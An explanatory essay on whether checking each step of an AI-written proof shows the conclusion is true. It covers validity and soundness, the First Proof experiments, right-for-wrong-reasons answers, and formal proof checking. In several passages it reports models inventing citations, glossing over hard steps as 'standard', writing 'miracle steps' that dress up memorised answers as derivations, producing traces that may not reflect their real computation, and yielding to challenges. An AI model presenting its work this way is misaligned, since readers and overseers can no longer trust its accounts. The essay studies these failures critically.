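# Does checking every step of an AI's argument show that its conclusion is right?

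## What does it mean to check an AI's reasoning step by step?

Checking an argument step by step means asking whether each inference follows from what came before it. Teachers have long marked homework this way, and journal referees check mathematical papers the same way, with varying thoroughness. The method now matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems write proofs, explanations and arguments for conclusions that nobody has reached before, and they sometimes produce fluent text that is false.

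When a model proves a new theorem, there is no known answer to check it against, as there is for a school exercise, so the reader has to judge the argument itself. Even a known proof may be of limited help if the model's proof takes a different route. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round of First Proof, a project in which research mathematicians set unpublished problems for AI systems. One system solved a problem about randomly driven differential equations in a very different way from the human proof. The organisers could not tell whether the new proof worked by comparing it with the one they had, so expert referees had to read it.

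### Steps, premises and soundness

A *step* is one inference in an argument, consisting of a conclusion and the earlier statements it relies on. A *premise* is a statement that the argument uses without deriving it, including any outside theorem or fact it cites. A step is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever the statements it relies on are true. Likewise, a whole argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are all true. A *sound argument* is a valid argument whose premises are all true, so its conclusion is also true.

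The *generator* is the system that produces the argument, and the *checker* is the person, model or program that judges whether the steps are valid. A *false acceptance* occurs when the checker accepts a faulty step or argument, and a *false rejection* occurs when the checker rejects a correct one.

The difference between a valid argument and a sound one matters in practice, as a failure from the first round of First Proof shows. The mathematician Martin Hairer asked whether a probability measure from quantum field theory still gives probability zero to exactly the same events after a smooth shift. It does not. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model would sometimes start from the false statement that this measure is equivalent to a simpler one, the free field measure, and then validly deduce the wrong answer. A checker who looked only at the deduction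 would find no error.

Checking only the inferences shows that the conclusion is true if the premises are. To show that the conclusion is true, someone also has to check the premises, either by tracing them to a proof or by confirming that the cited source contains them and that the source's conditions hold in this case.

### Hallucination in an argument

Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, describes AI hallucinations as outputs that appear plausible but contain fabricated or inaccurate information. Most familiar examples are factual errors, but in reasoning, a hallucination is either an invented premise or an inference that does not follow.

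*FG-PRM* (Li, Luo and Du, 2024) uses a finer classification, sorting the errors that language models make in mathematical exercises into six types and labelling them step by step. Three types are conflicts with material the model already has: the user's information, the user's instructions, or its own earlier steps. The other three are miscalculations, false facts and fabrications, which a checker has to test against something outside the text. One example in the paper is a solution that states that a week has seven days and then multiplies 24 hours by six.

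Research mathematics supplies less obvious cases, and Abouzaid and colleagues collected several when they tested Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro in February 2026:

- An invented theorem. On a question in algebraic topology, some runs cited lemmas from the work of Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel that do not exist. One run made up an entire paper and credited the result to it.
- A misquoted real theorem. On the same question, some runs made false statements about which objects the tom Dieck splitting applies to. The splitting is a genuine theorem, but it does not cover everything those runs claimed for it.
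- An inference that does not follow. A proof about smoothing a surface made of flat faces worked near each corner and near each edge, and then asserted that one can choose these regions so that they do not overlap. An edge ends at a corner, so any region around the one meets any region around the other.

A model can invent a premise without inventing a reference for it. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, used a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to generate eight proofs on three of the First Proof questions. They confirmed no fabricated citations in them, yet every proof rested on at least one important claim without adequate support. One run, for example, introduced Hairer's false equivalence as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". In other runs the model applied a real theorem where its conditions fail.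 Looking up the references would not have caught these problems, though eight proofs from one modest model are weak evidence of how often they occur.

Stronger systems had related problems in the second round, a few months later. Referees repeatedly found that AI solutions treated the routine parts in meticulous detail but hurried over the hardest step, sometimes appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that lacks the claimed result. Systems have improved quickly since. In the third round, whose results came out in October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems and a system called ProofCouncil solved nine, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Those totals may include proofs with minor errors, because solutions with easily repaired errors could still count as correct, as *From Solvers to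 Research* (2026) points out. The totals also don't show whether any particular proof is correct, so its reader still needs to find that out.

### What counts as "the process"

People who want to check an AI's reasoning often say that they want to check its process. The word covers three quite different things.

The *internal computation* is the arithmetic inside the model. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives the example of a chess-playing neural network that applies a long sequence of matrix multiplications to a position and returns a number, though no human can look at the matrices and explain what insight about chess they contain. A step check requires statements, with some offered as grounds for others, so it cannot be applied to the computation, which consists of numbers.

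The *reasoning trace* is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. It contains statements and can read like a person thinking aloud, but it need not reflect the model's internal computation. It is also a working document and can be messy. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) examines traces from eight models in the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen families, all working on research-level problems. An automated pipeline extracted 19,864 mentions of outside references and, after searching the web, labelled 3,492 of them (17.6%) fake. Newer models produced more fakes per trace than their predecessors. However, these counts come from the traces, and a model may drop a bad reference before it writes up its answer.

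The *written argument* is the finished text the generator offers to support its conclusion. A step check normally covers only this text. In the second round of First Proof, the organisers made every system log its reasoning, but the referees graded the written solutions.

Sometimes the checker is deliberately shown only part of the AI's work. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a system in which some AI agents write proofs and others verify them. They found that a model asked to check its own proof in the same session tended to accept it, errors included. Their verifier therefore receives only the problem and the proof document. Withholding the prover's reasoning and earlier attempts removes a source of bias and makes the check more independent.

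### A worked check: the proof that 2 = 1

A well-known false proof in algebra shows what a checker does with a written argument. Let a and b be equal, nonzero numbers.

| Line | Statement | Reason given | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = b | Premise | Nothing to derive |
| 2 | a² = ab | Multiply both sides by a | Yes |
| 3 | a² − b² = ab − b² | Subtract b² from both sides | Yes |
| 4 | (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b) | Factor both sides | Yes |
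| 5 | a + b = b | Divide both sides by a − b | No |
| 6 | 2b = b | Replace a with b, by line 1 | Yes, from lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | 2 = 1 | Divide both sides by b | Yes, from line 6, since b is not zero |

Line 5 relies on the rule that if xz = yz and z is not zero, then x = y. Here z is a − b, which is zero by line 1, so the rule does not apply. If a = b = 1, for example, line 4 becomes 0 × 2 = 1 × 0, which is true, but line 5 becomes 2 = 1, which is false. A valid step cannot lead from a true statement to a false one, so the step from line 4 to line 5 is invalid.

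Lines 6 and 7 are valid inferences, but they rely on a false statement and carry the error forward. A checker therefore looks for the first bad step, because everything that depends on it is unsupported, however careful the later work may be. Paul Nelson, who set a First Proof question in representation theory, checked a failed AI solution in the same way. Its plan could not succeed, so Nelson looked for the first claim about a certain function that was stronger than what is generally true. The error was a "standard" existence result whose stated condition never holds.

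To judge line 5, a checker needs only line 1, line 4 and the rule for division. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof, or how or why. Dividing by zero would still be an error if a model had arrived at that step after a million words of hidden working. The checker also doesn't need to notice that the last line is absurd. A reader can tell from the absurdity that there is an error somewhere, but not where, and a plausible new theorem wouldn't provide even that clue.

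Checking a proof line by line also reveals little about its author. A teacher might write this proof on the board to amuse a class and still be good at algebra. The check can show whether this argument establishes its conclusion, but not whether the person or AI that produced it will get the next one right.

### Ordinary-language proofs and formal proofs

The table is more explicit than most mathematics. A textbook might go from line 3 to line 5 with the word "simplifying", and many versions of the joke never mention that b must not be zero, although line 7 depends on it. An ordinary-language proof leaves out whatever its author expects a trained reader to supply. This keeps proofs short enough to read, but the checker must reconstruct the missing steps before judging them, and a word like "clearly" doesn't show whether the omitted step is trivial or impossible.

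A *formal proof* states every step in a language exact enough for a program to check each inference. The German logician Gottlob Frege published such a language in 1879. Others had worked out the logical symbolism by the 1920s, when the mathematician David Hilbert made formal proofs themselves an object of mathematical study. Hilbert's *On the infinite* (1926) defines a proof as a figure built from deductions, each of which concludes T from a formula S and the formula "S implies T". Each formula that goes into a deduction must be an axiom or the last formula of an earlier deduction, or must come from one of these by substitution. Nesterov restates the definition as a sequence of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ, in which every statement Aᵢ either is an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". Other definitions allow more rules, but according to Cut the Knot's *Theories and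 Proofs*, the important feature of all of them is that the sequence is finite, so a checker will eventually reach the end.

Two of the axioms that Hilbert (1927), in *The Foundations of Mathematics*, lists are enough for a complete example. One is A → (B → A), where the arrow means "implies". The other is (A → (A → B)) → (A → B). From them one can prove that A implies A:

1. A → (A → A). This is the first axiom with A put in place of B.
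2. (A → (A → A)) → (A → A). This is the second axiom with the same substitution.
3. A → A. Line 2 has the form "S implies T", and its S is exactly line 1, so T follows.

Checking the proof only requires comparing strings of symbols, so the checker doesn't need to know what A stands for, and two competent checkers cannot disagree about the result. Hilbert called a formalised proof "a concrete and surveyable object" that one person can communicate to another from beginning to end. But even proving that a statement implies itself takes three lines. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit an article whose proofs keep strictly to Hilbert's system. Software such as Lean, a widely used language and program for writing and checking formal proofs, made formal proof practical for serious mathematics.

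A formal proof checker rejects the false step in the proof that 2 = 1. That step cancels the factor a − b, but the cancellation rule requires a proof that the factor is not zero, and none exists because a = b. The checker also rejects invented theorems. *Construction-Verification* (2026) describes a model that tried to finish a Lean proof by citing a theorem named convexHull_eq_sInter, which does not exist, and Lean reported an error. In an ordinary-language proof, an invented theorem goes unnoticed until someone looks it up.

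Formalising can expose an omission that the author had not noticed. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026) describes submitting a long proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different positive square numbers. A reviewer doubted the proof but did not look for the error, and suggested formalising the argument in Lean. Fukui, a psychiatrist who had never written Lean code, spent months doing so with AI coding agents. Lean accepted one reduction after another. But to formalise the last step, Fukui had to write down, as a separate claim, something the manuscript had skipped. The whole result depended on that claim, and the manuscript contained no proof of it.

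## How can faulty reasoning reach a correct conclusion?

The fraction 16/64 equals 1/4, and a pupil can get that answer by crossing out the two sixes. That step is invalid because cancelling works only for a factor that the top and bottom share, and 6 is not a factor of either number.

The pupil was lucky, because the same rule fails for almost all fractions of the form (10a + b)/(10b + c), where a, b and c are digits from 1 to 9. The rule crosses out b and leaves a/c. There are 729 such fractions. In nine of them, such as 33/33, all three digits are the same, so the rule always gives the right value. For the other 720, cross-multiplying shows that the rule gives the right value exactly when 10ab = c(9a + b). Only four of these, 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, meet that condition. In a typical failure, the rule turns 13/34, which is about 0.38, into 1/4.

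Professional mathematicians can also reach a correct conclusion through faulty reasoning. In 1879 Alfred Kempe, an English lawyer and mathematician, published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Every map has a region with at most five neighbours. Kempe removed such a region, coloured the rest of the map, and put the region back. If its neighbours used all four colours, he freed one by swapping two colours along a connected chain of regions. With five neighbours he sometimes needed two swaps. The proof fails here because, although each swap is valid by itself, the first can break the chain that makes the second safe.

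Kempe's proof of the four color theorem was accepted for eleven years, until Percy Heawood drew a map in 1890 on which the two color swaps interfere with each other. Heawood had refuted the argument, but the theorem is true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a long computer calculation, and they still used Kempe's chains.

### What a right answer reveals about the reasoning

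How far a right answer counts in favour of the reasoning behind it depends on how easily faulty reasoning could have produced the same answer. Let v be the share of a generator's solutions in which the reasoning is valid, and let g be the chance that a faulty solution still ends in the right answer. Assume that the premises are true, so that valid reasoning always gives the right answer. Then a share v of all solutions is valid and right, a share (1 − v)g is faulty and right, and

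P(valid reasoning, given a right answer) = v / (v + (1 − v)g).

Suppose the reasoning is sound in 60% of arguments, so v is 0.6. If the task is to judge a conjecture true or false, a faulty argument has roughly an even chance of being right, so g is 0.5. The share of right answers that come from sound reasoning is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 75%, and the other quarter come from faulty reasoning. If the answer is instead a three-digit number that faulty reasoning gets right once in 1,000 tries, the share from sound reasoning rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.001), or 99.9%.

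A new theorem is more like the yes/no case. Even if someone later confirms that it is true, that is fairly weak evidence that the original proof worked, as Kempe's case shows.

The 99.9% figure also depends on faulty solutions producing random numbers, and often they don't. One reason is that some answers are more common than others. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial arithmetic problems whose answers range from 0 to 22. A random guess would be right about 4% of the time, but always answering 0 is right about 15% of the time, because a zero anywhere in a chain of multiplications makes the result zero.

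A model may also have the answer before it writes any reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a small model give final answers with no working and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. Across four sets of mathematics problems, those 64 answers included the correct one for between 33% and 73% of the problems. By comparison, 64 different blind guesses at a number from 0 to 999 would include the right one 6.4% of the time.

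The same researchers call a sudden jump to a correct result without a proper derivation a "miracle step". When the model's written solution to a problem had contained one, the correct answer was among the 64 guesses 83% of the time, compared with 63% when the solution had other flaws. Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorised some answers from its training data, though they acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation and that clever approximation could also play a part. Either way, g can be far above 1 in 1,000. If g were 0.3, the 99.9% would fall to 83%.

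### How often models are right for bad reasons

Mang and colleagues also had four annotators read solutions in which the small model reached the right answer by unsound reasoning. They sorted the flaws into six types.

| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Dividing by x without ruling out x = 0, when x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
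| Generalising from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then concluding that a rule always holds | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct x = 1003 after some confused working | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Taking a triangle to be equilateral, when the largest one happens to be | 18 |
| Error that does not affect the answer | Finding x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

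Some of these errors are much worse than others. One extra line can fix an argument that failed to rule out x = 0, but a miracle step jumps to the answer, leaving no argument to repair.

Larger models made such mistakes too. The researchers took 32 questions on which the small model's correct answers had all come from flawed reasoning, and gave them to four leading models of 2025. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them through flawed reasoning. The figures were 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. The researchers chose questions that invite this kind of error, so the results don't show how often it happens in general.

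*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. Physicists annotated most of the solutions and AI models annotated all of them, marking the first false step, if any, in each. The lead author settled disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained an error.

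Of the 237 solutions, 130 had no error, so v in the formula is 0.55. Of the 107 with an error, 24 still gave the right answer, so g is 0.22. This means 84% of the right answers came with error-free reasoning. But only two of the 24 errors undermined the argument for the answer, and if only those two count as faulty, the figure rises to 99%. Of the other 22, eight were in exploratory work or were repaired later, seven concerned side claims, and seven were calculation slips that made no difference to the answer.

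Those two solutions are good examples of luck:

- One question asked, in effect, whether a violin's resonance frequency rises or falls when the player fits a mute to the bridge. The model correctly answered that it falls, but the reason it gave was that the amplitude decreases, which is a different quantity. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass.
- The other asked how many of a set of physical values lie below 14. The model wrongly inferred that the values above zero come in equal pairs. In fact the two that mattered were about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so the count was still right.

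The true number of errors may be higher, because the annotators had the correct answers, and a right answer can make a bad step easier to overlook.

Solutions to competition problems show a similar pattern. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) describes a panel of AI models that examined Nemotron 3 Super's solutions to problems from the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The panel found an average of 0.99 defects per solution when the answer was right, 0.17 of them fatal to the argument, and 4.86 when it was wrong, 2.31 of them fatal. A right answer is therefore evidence of better reasoning, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is sound.

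### More attempts, more lucky answers

Researchers often test models with Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved if any of K attempts gives the right answer. One weakness of this measure is that each extra attempt is another chance for faulty reasoning to reach the right answer by luck.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, under which at least one attempt must have both a right answer and correct reasoning. ("CoT" stands for "chain of thought", another name for a reasoning trace.) To test whether rewarding a model only for right answers also improves its reasoning, they compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained this way, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. A smaller model judged each solution three times.

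By the ordinary measure, the untrained model caught up with the trained one and then overtook it as the number of attempts grew. By the stricter measure, the trained model clearly led at every number of attempts on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, because many of the untrained model's successes in later attempts had come from bad reasoning. The difference was smaller or absent on three other problem sets, two of which may have been too easy or already in the training data. The judge was also fallible and sometimes gave conflicting verdicts on the same solution.

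One of the untrained model's lucky answers was to a problem about a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola. The task was to find the greatest number that is always less than the square of the diagonal BD. The solution wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square, which would make the squared diagonal 960. It then gave the distance from the centre to a corner as a/2 but placed the corner at (a/2, a/2), which is farther away. This second error halved 960 to 480, the correct answer.

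Training that rewards right answers can also reward the bad reasoning that reaches them. Wen and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of this training, that it still favours correct reasoning as long as correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. The less often incorrect reasoning reaches the right answer, the stronger the effect. However, a model with a bad habit that happens to give right answers will be rewarded for the habit.

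Correct answers reached through faulty reasoning can make up a large part of a model's score. When Mang and colleagues gave their small model 1,024 attempts at each 2024 AIME problem, it found the right answer to about 58% of the problems but produced a solution that an AI judge accepted as sound for only 26.7%. Rewarding the same starting model for the quality of its reasoning raised the second figure to 62.6%. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also reports a gap between automatic marking of answers and manual marking of solutions, which persisted as the number of attempts grew.

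### Does the content of a reasoning trace matter?

Some researchers have deliberately trained models on reasoning traces that don't match the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a correct path, and a log of how a standard search algorithm had looked for the path. The models learned to write such a log before answering, and a program could check every line. For another set of models, the researchers shuffled the logs so that each maze was paired with the log for a different maze.

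On new mazes of the kind used in training, models trained on paths alone solved 10.0%, and models trained with correct logs solved 79.9%. Models trained with mismatched logs solved 83.3%, even though every log they wrote was invalid. On mazes that needed a longer search than any in training, nearly half of the correct paths from models trained with correct logs also came with an invalid log.

Puduppully and colleagues, who include two members of the maze team, ran a similar experiment with their arithmetic problems and got a different result. Models trained on mismatched traces solved 82% of problems of familiar length, compared with 88% for models with no trace. On longer problems, the models trained on mismatched traces did about as well as if they had always answered 0. Only correct traces helped in this experiment, and they helped a great deal.

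Partly garbled traces did help, so a trace can evidently be useful to a model without being a valid derivation. Models trained on traces with only the first tenth scrambled solved 60% of the longest problems, although none of the traces they produced passed the checking program. Models trained on clean traces solved 58%.

The models trained on clean traces also became less dependable as problems grew longer. At 15 operations, the longest they had seen in training, 0.5% of their right answers had an invalid trace. At 20 operations the share was 7.5%, and at 23 it was 31.6%. Almost half of the invalid traces at 23 operations were malformed. The rest had correct arithmetic, and their errors showed up only when the program compared them with the problem. Usually a step had used the wrong quantity. If two quantities both equal 21, for example, using the wrong one still gives the right total.

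These models were tiny by current standards, but larger ones can also learn from bad examples. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that models trained only on incorrect traces reached 97.7% of the mathematical accuracy of models trained on correct ones. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) also found that incorrect samples did little harm. A trace that ends in a wrong answer may still consist mostly of good steps, which would help explain these results.

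Other results are more mixed. In the question-answering tests in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), correct traces worked best on one dataset, incorrect traces on another, and no traces on a third. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compares wordy and concise traces across 25 models. For most models trained to reason, extra length made almost no difference, and where it did help, the benefit came from text that checked the work. The content of a trace therefore seems to matter in some settings, but nobody has a general account of when.

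Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes how sharply researchers disagree about this. Subbarao Kambhampati, who worked on both the maze and the arithmetic experiments, compares traces to mumbling that jogs the memory. His working hypothesis is that models retrieve something close to an answer from their training data, and that the words before it need not mean much. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the company's models reason as a human would. He thinks some earlier critical results from Apple researchers are wrong and based on a quirk of now-obsolete models.

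Both sides accept that the models produce important correct results, including an OpenAI model's May 2026 solution of the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. They disagree about how the models get there. Bubeck thinks it is more productive to discuss what the models can do. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who studies AI reasoning, replies that people need right answers for the right reasons to trust the systems. She worries mainly about whether the models' future answers will be right, rather than about finished proofs that someone has checked.

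### Luck and knowledge

Philosophers have long studied beliefs that are true by luck. Bertrand Russell gave the example of someone who looks at a stopped clock just when it shows the right time. The person's belief about the time is true, but few people would call it knowledge.

In 1963 Edmund Gettier used similar cases to argue against the view that knowledge is justified true belief. In one of them, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. Smith's belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but he doesn't know it. His inference is valid, but it rests on the false premise that Jones will get the job.

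One response is to ask how the person formed the belief. According to *process reliabilism*, a theory that Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Crossing out digits fails this test, since it works in 4 cases out of 720. The stopped clock is harder to classify, because reading a clock is usually a reliable way to tell the time but reading a stopped clock is not. The theory needs a principle for deciding which description to use.

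A different test, the *safety condition*, requires that the person could not easily have formed a false belief in the same way. The true belief formed by looking at the stopped clock fails this test, because looking a few minutes later would have produced a false one. *Epistemic luck* is the luck of believing something true on grounds that could easily have led to a false belief.

The belief that 16/64 equals 1/4 could never have been false, so applying the safety condition in mathematics requires considering nearby questions too. The pupil who crosses out digits would get 13/34 wrong. Likewise, if the physics question had asked how many values lie below 11.82 instead of 14, the model's assumption about equal pairs would have given the wrong count.

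### Can AI be reliable but unsafe?

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, applies the safety condition to AI. The argument has three parts:

1. Knowledge requires safety, and a source can be reliable without being safe. Suppose a parachute opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail at every jump. It is reliable in the statistical sense, but it could easily fail.
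2. Generative AI is like that parachute. It usually gives accurate answers, but hallucinations reveal that it is indifferent to the truth, so it can easily give false ones.
3. Therefore nobody can gain knowledge just by trusting what generative AI produces, even when it is right.

A lottery shows why someone might accept the first part. Before seeing the result, a ticket holder can be almost certain the ticket has lost, but doesn't know it. Reading the result in a good newspaper does give knowledge, although newspapers occasionally make mistakes. Pritchard's explanation is that the ticket would have won if just a few balls had fallen differently, whereas a newspaper takes care to print the right numbers.

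The second part is weaker. Hallucinations show that some AI answers are unsafe, but not that all of them are. A model might invent a lemma in algebraic topology and still name the capital of France correctly however the question is worded. Pritchard also points out that models usually withdraw a false statement as soon as a user challenges it, and takes this as a sign of indifference to truth. But a model that does this may withdraw true statements too when challenged, so the behavior is little evidence of how easily the original answer could have been false.

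Safety is better judged for particular kinds of question, and researchers can help by changing a problem slightly and seeing whether the answer is still right. The arithmetic models did very well on problems of familiar length and much worse on slightly longer ones, so their answers could be safe for problems with 15 operations but unsafe for problems with 23. Users who don't know at what length accuracy drops have good reason to be cautious. This supports a more modest version of Pritchard's conclusion, in which trusting an AI's answer alone is a poor way to gain knowledge when questions are new or unusually hard.

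Pritchard allows that people can learn with the help of AI. A user who checks an answer for errors and finds independent support for it is no longer just trusting the source. If a mathematician confirms every step and premise of an AI's proof, her belief in the conclusion rests on the proof. Whether that belief is safe then depends on how easily she could have missed a mistake.

She may still have been lucky to get the proof. Perhaps a model produced 1,000 attempts and only one was valid, or she found the proof in a book she had opened by accident. This kind of luck doesn't weaken the proof, just as a clear fingerprint is still good evidence if a detective finds it by chance. The pupil who crossed out the sixes had a different kind of luck, because nothing in the method connected it to the right answer.

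## If every step is valid, does it matter how the argument was found?

A short proof shows that true premises and valid steps always lead to a true conclusion, no matter how the argument was found.

### Why valid steps are enough

Number the statements in an argument, and suppose that each one is either a true premise or the conclusion of a valid step that relies only on statements with lower numbers. The claim is that every statement in the argument is true, including the last. The proof uses mathematical induction on the number of steps:

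1. An argument with no steps consists only of premises, which are true by assumption.
2. Suppose the claim holds for every argument with k steps, and take an argument with k + 1. Set its last step aside. What remains has k steps, so every statement in it is true.
3. The last step relies only on those true statements. Because the step is valid, its conclusion is true too, so the claim also holds for k + 1 steps.

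The proof starts with arguments of zero steps and extends to arguments of any finite length. It depends only on the premises, the steps and their order, so it holds whether the argument came from a professor, a language model or a random process.

The order of the steps does matter. Someone could use "3 is even" to support "2 is odd", and then use "2 is odd" to support "3 is even". Both steps would be valid, but both conclusions would be false. The numbering rule excludes this, because whichever statement comes first would have to rely on a later one.

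Proofs by contradiction start from something false, but they don't break the rule about true premises, because the false statement is a supposition and not a premise. Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime, for example, supposes that there is one and calls it N. Each line that depends on this supposition is short for "if N is the largest prime, then …", and that conditional can be true even though the supposition is false.

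The proof assumes that the steps really are valid, which is not quite the same as a checker having passed them.

### Discovery and justification

In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the *context of discovery*, how someone arrived at an idea, from the *context of justification*, the reasons for accepting it. A famous mathematical example is Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras who in 1913 sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy pages of formulas with almost no proofs. Ramanujan credited a family goddess with some of his inspiration. Many of the formulas were correct, but some of his claims about prime numbers were false. The true and false results had the same origin, so mathematicians had to tell them apart by proof.

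Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, apply the same idea to current mathematics. They imagine two identical papers, one written by a person who used no AI and the other entirely by an AI. If one proves its theorem, the other does too, but they differ in what a reader can infer about the author. A careful paper used to be good evidence that somebody understood the subject, and now it may not be.

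The philosopher Kenny Easwaran proposed in 2009 that a proof must be *transferable*, meaning that a relevant expert will become convinced of the conclusion just by considering each step. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, explain the idea by contrasting proofs with the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers. The test does a calculation with a randomly chosen number smaller than the one being tested. A prime always passes, but an odd number that is not prime passes for at most a quarter of the possible choices. Its chance of passing ten independent rounds is therefore less than one in a million.

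That is excellent evidence, but its strength depends on how the picks were made. The number 2,047 is 23 × 89, yet it passes the test for 242 of the 2,046 possible picks, including 2. Someone who chose only from those 242 could produce a record of a hundred passes without any calculation errors. A reader therefore needs to know something about how the record was produced. By contrast, anyone can multiply 23 by 89 and confirm that 2,047 is not prime, whoever suggested the factors.

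### Can a computer supply part of a proof?

Easwaran's requirement is harder to apply when an argument is too long for any expert to consider each step. Philosophers first argued about this at length over the four colour theorem, which Appel and Haken had reduced to a list of cases and checked by computer. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, put the list at 1,834 cases and the computing time at over a month.

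In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem had changed the kind of knowledge mathematicians had. A traditional proof is *surveyable*, meaning a person can grasp and verify it as a whole. Nobody could survey the computer's work, so believing the theorem also required believing that carefully written programs reliably produce true results. Only experience can support that belief. Tymoczko concluded that people did know the theorem, but partly from an experiment, as a physicist knows the result of a measurement.

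Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that this was not new. Many traditional proofs contain long calculations, and their readers rely on the empirical assumption that somebody did them correctly. Some human proofs aren't surveyable either. Tanswell and Berg give the example of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills thousands of pages across many papers. No individual can take in all of it, and even the mathematicians involved expect it to contain errors, though they think experts could easily fix them.

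In 1998, Tyler Burge rejected the comparison with experiments. Suppose someone halfway through a proof remembers proving a lemma that morning. She doesn't test her memory first or cite it in the finished proof. Her grounds for the lemma are that morning's reasoning, which her memory has preserved. Burge calls memory a *rational resource*, and thinks people may rely on such resources unless they have a reason for doubt. A thermometer is different because it provides information that reasoning alone could not. Burge groups Appel and Haken's computer with memory rather than with thermometers, because it carried out reasoning that they understood and could in principle have done themselves.

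Burge and Tymoczko therefore disagree about whether evidence that the machine works is part of the grounds for believing the theorem. Duede and Davey, who side with Burge, accept that people must test a computer before relying on it. They think the tests show that the machine can carry out the reasoning, while the reasoning itself supports the theorem. On either view, it makes no difference how Appel and Haken came up with their strategy, because even Tymoczko's extra premise is about the program that worked through the cases.

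### Knowledge from a proof that nobody can read

Duede and Davey extend Burge's account to neural networks. Appel and Haken's program was *mathematically transparent* to them because they knew what procedure it followed and how its code carried that procedure out. They could in principle have said at any moment which case it was considering and what it was doing with that case. Nobody can do this for a trained neural network, even though every number inside it can be inspected. Moradifam (2026) points out in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* that this opacity differs in kind from that of the four colour proof.

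Suppose a network has learned to tell which graphs can be coloured with four colours and has never made a mistake in testing. It then classifies all the graphs on Appel and Haken's list as colourable. Duede and Davey think this would give strong *inductive* support for the claim, meaning support from past cases, not mathematical induction. It would not give mathematical knowledge, because nobody could say what reasoning the network had done, if any. Burge says much the same about trusting a mathematical genius whose explanations no one can follow.

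The situation changes when the model produces something that people can check. Duede and Davey's example is a 2023 result about *cap sets*. A cap set is a set of points with coordinates 0, 1 or 2 in which no three different points add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. Researchers used a language model to write and improve programs that search for such sets, and one program found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. For any two points, exactly one third point completes a forbidden triple, so a checker can go through all 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third point is never in the set. This check doesn't depend on how the model wrote the program.

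Duede and Davey then consider a formal proof, stored by a model, that is too long for any human to check. A person can write a program that checks the proof the way a human would. The programmer could say, for example, that the program is now checking whether inference 15,435 is a correct use of *modus ponens*, the rule that leads from A and "A implies B" to B. Duede and Davey conclude that if the program finds no errors, its users know that a correct proof exists and therefore that the theorem is true. Their knowledge comes from the transparent checker, so the model can remain completely opaque.

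This works only if the model actually supplies the proof. If it merely reports having found one, its users still have only inductive support.

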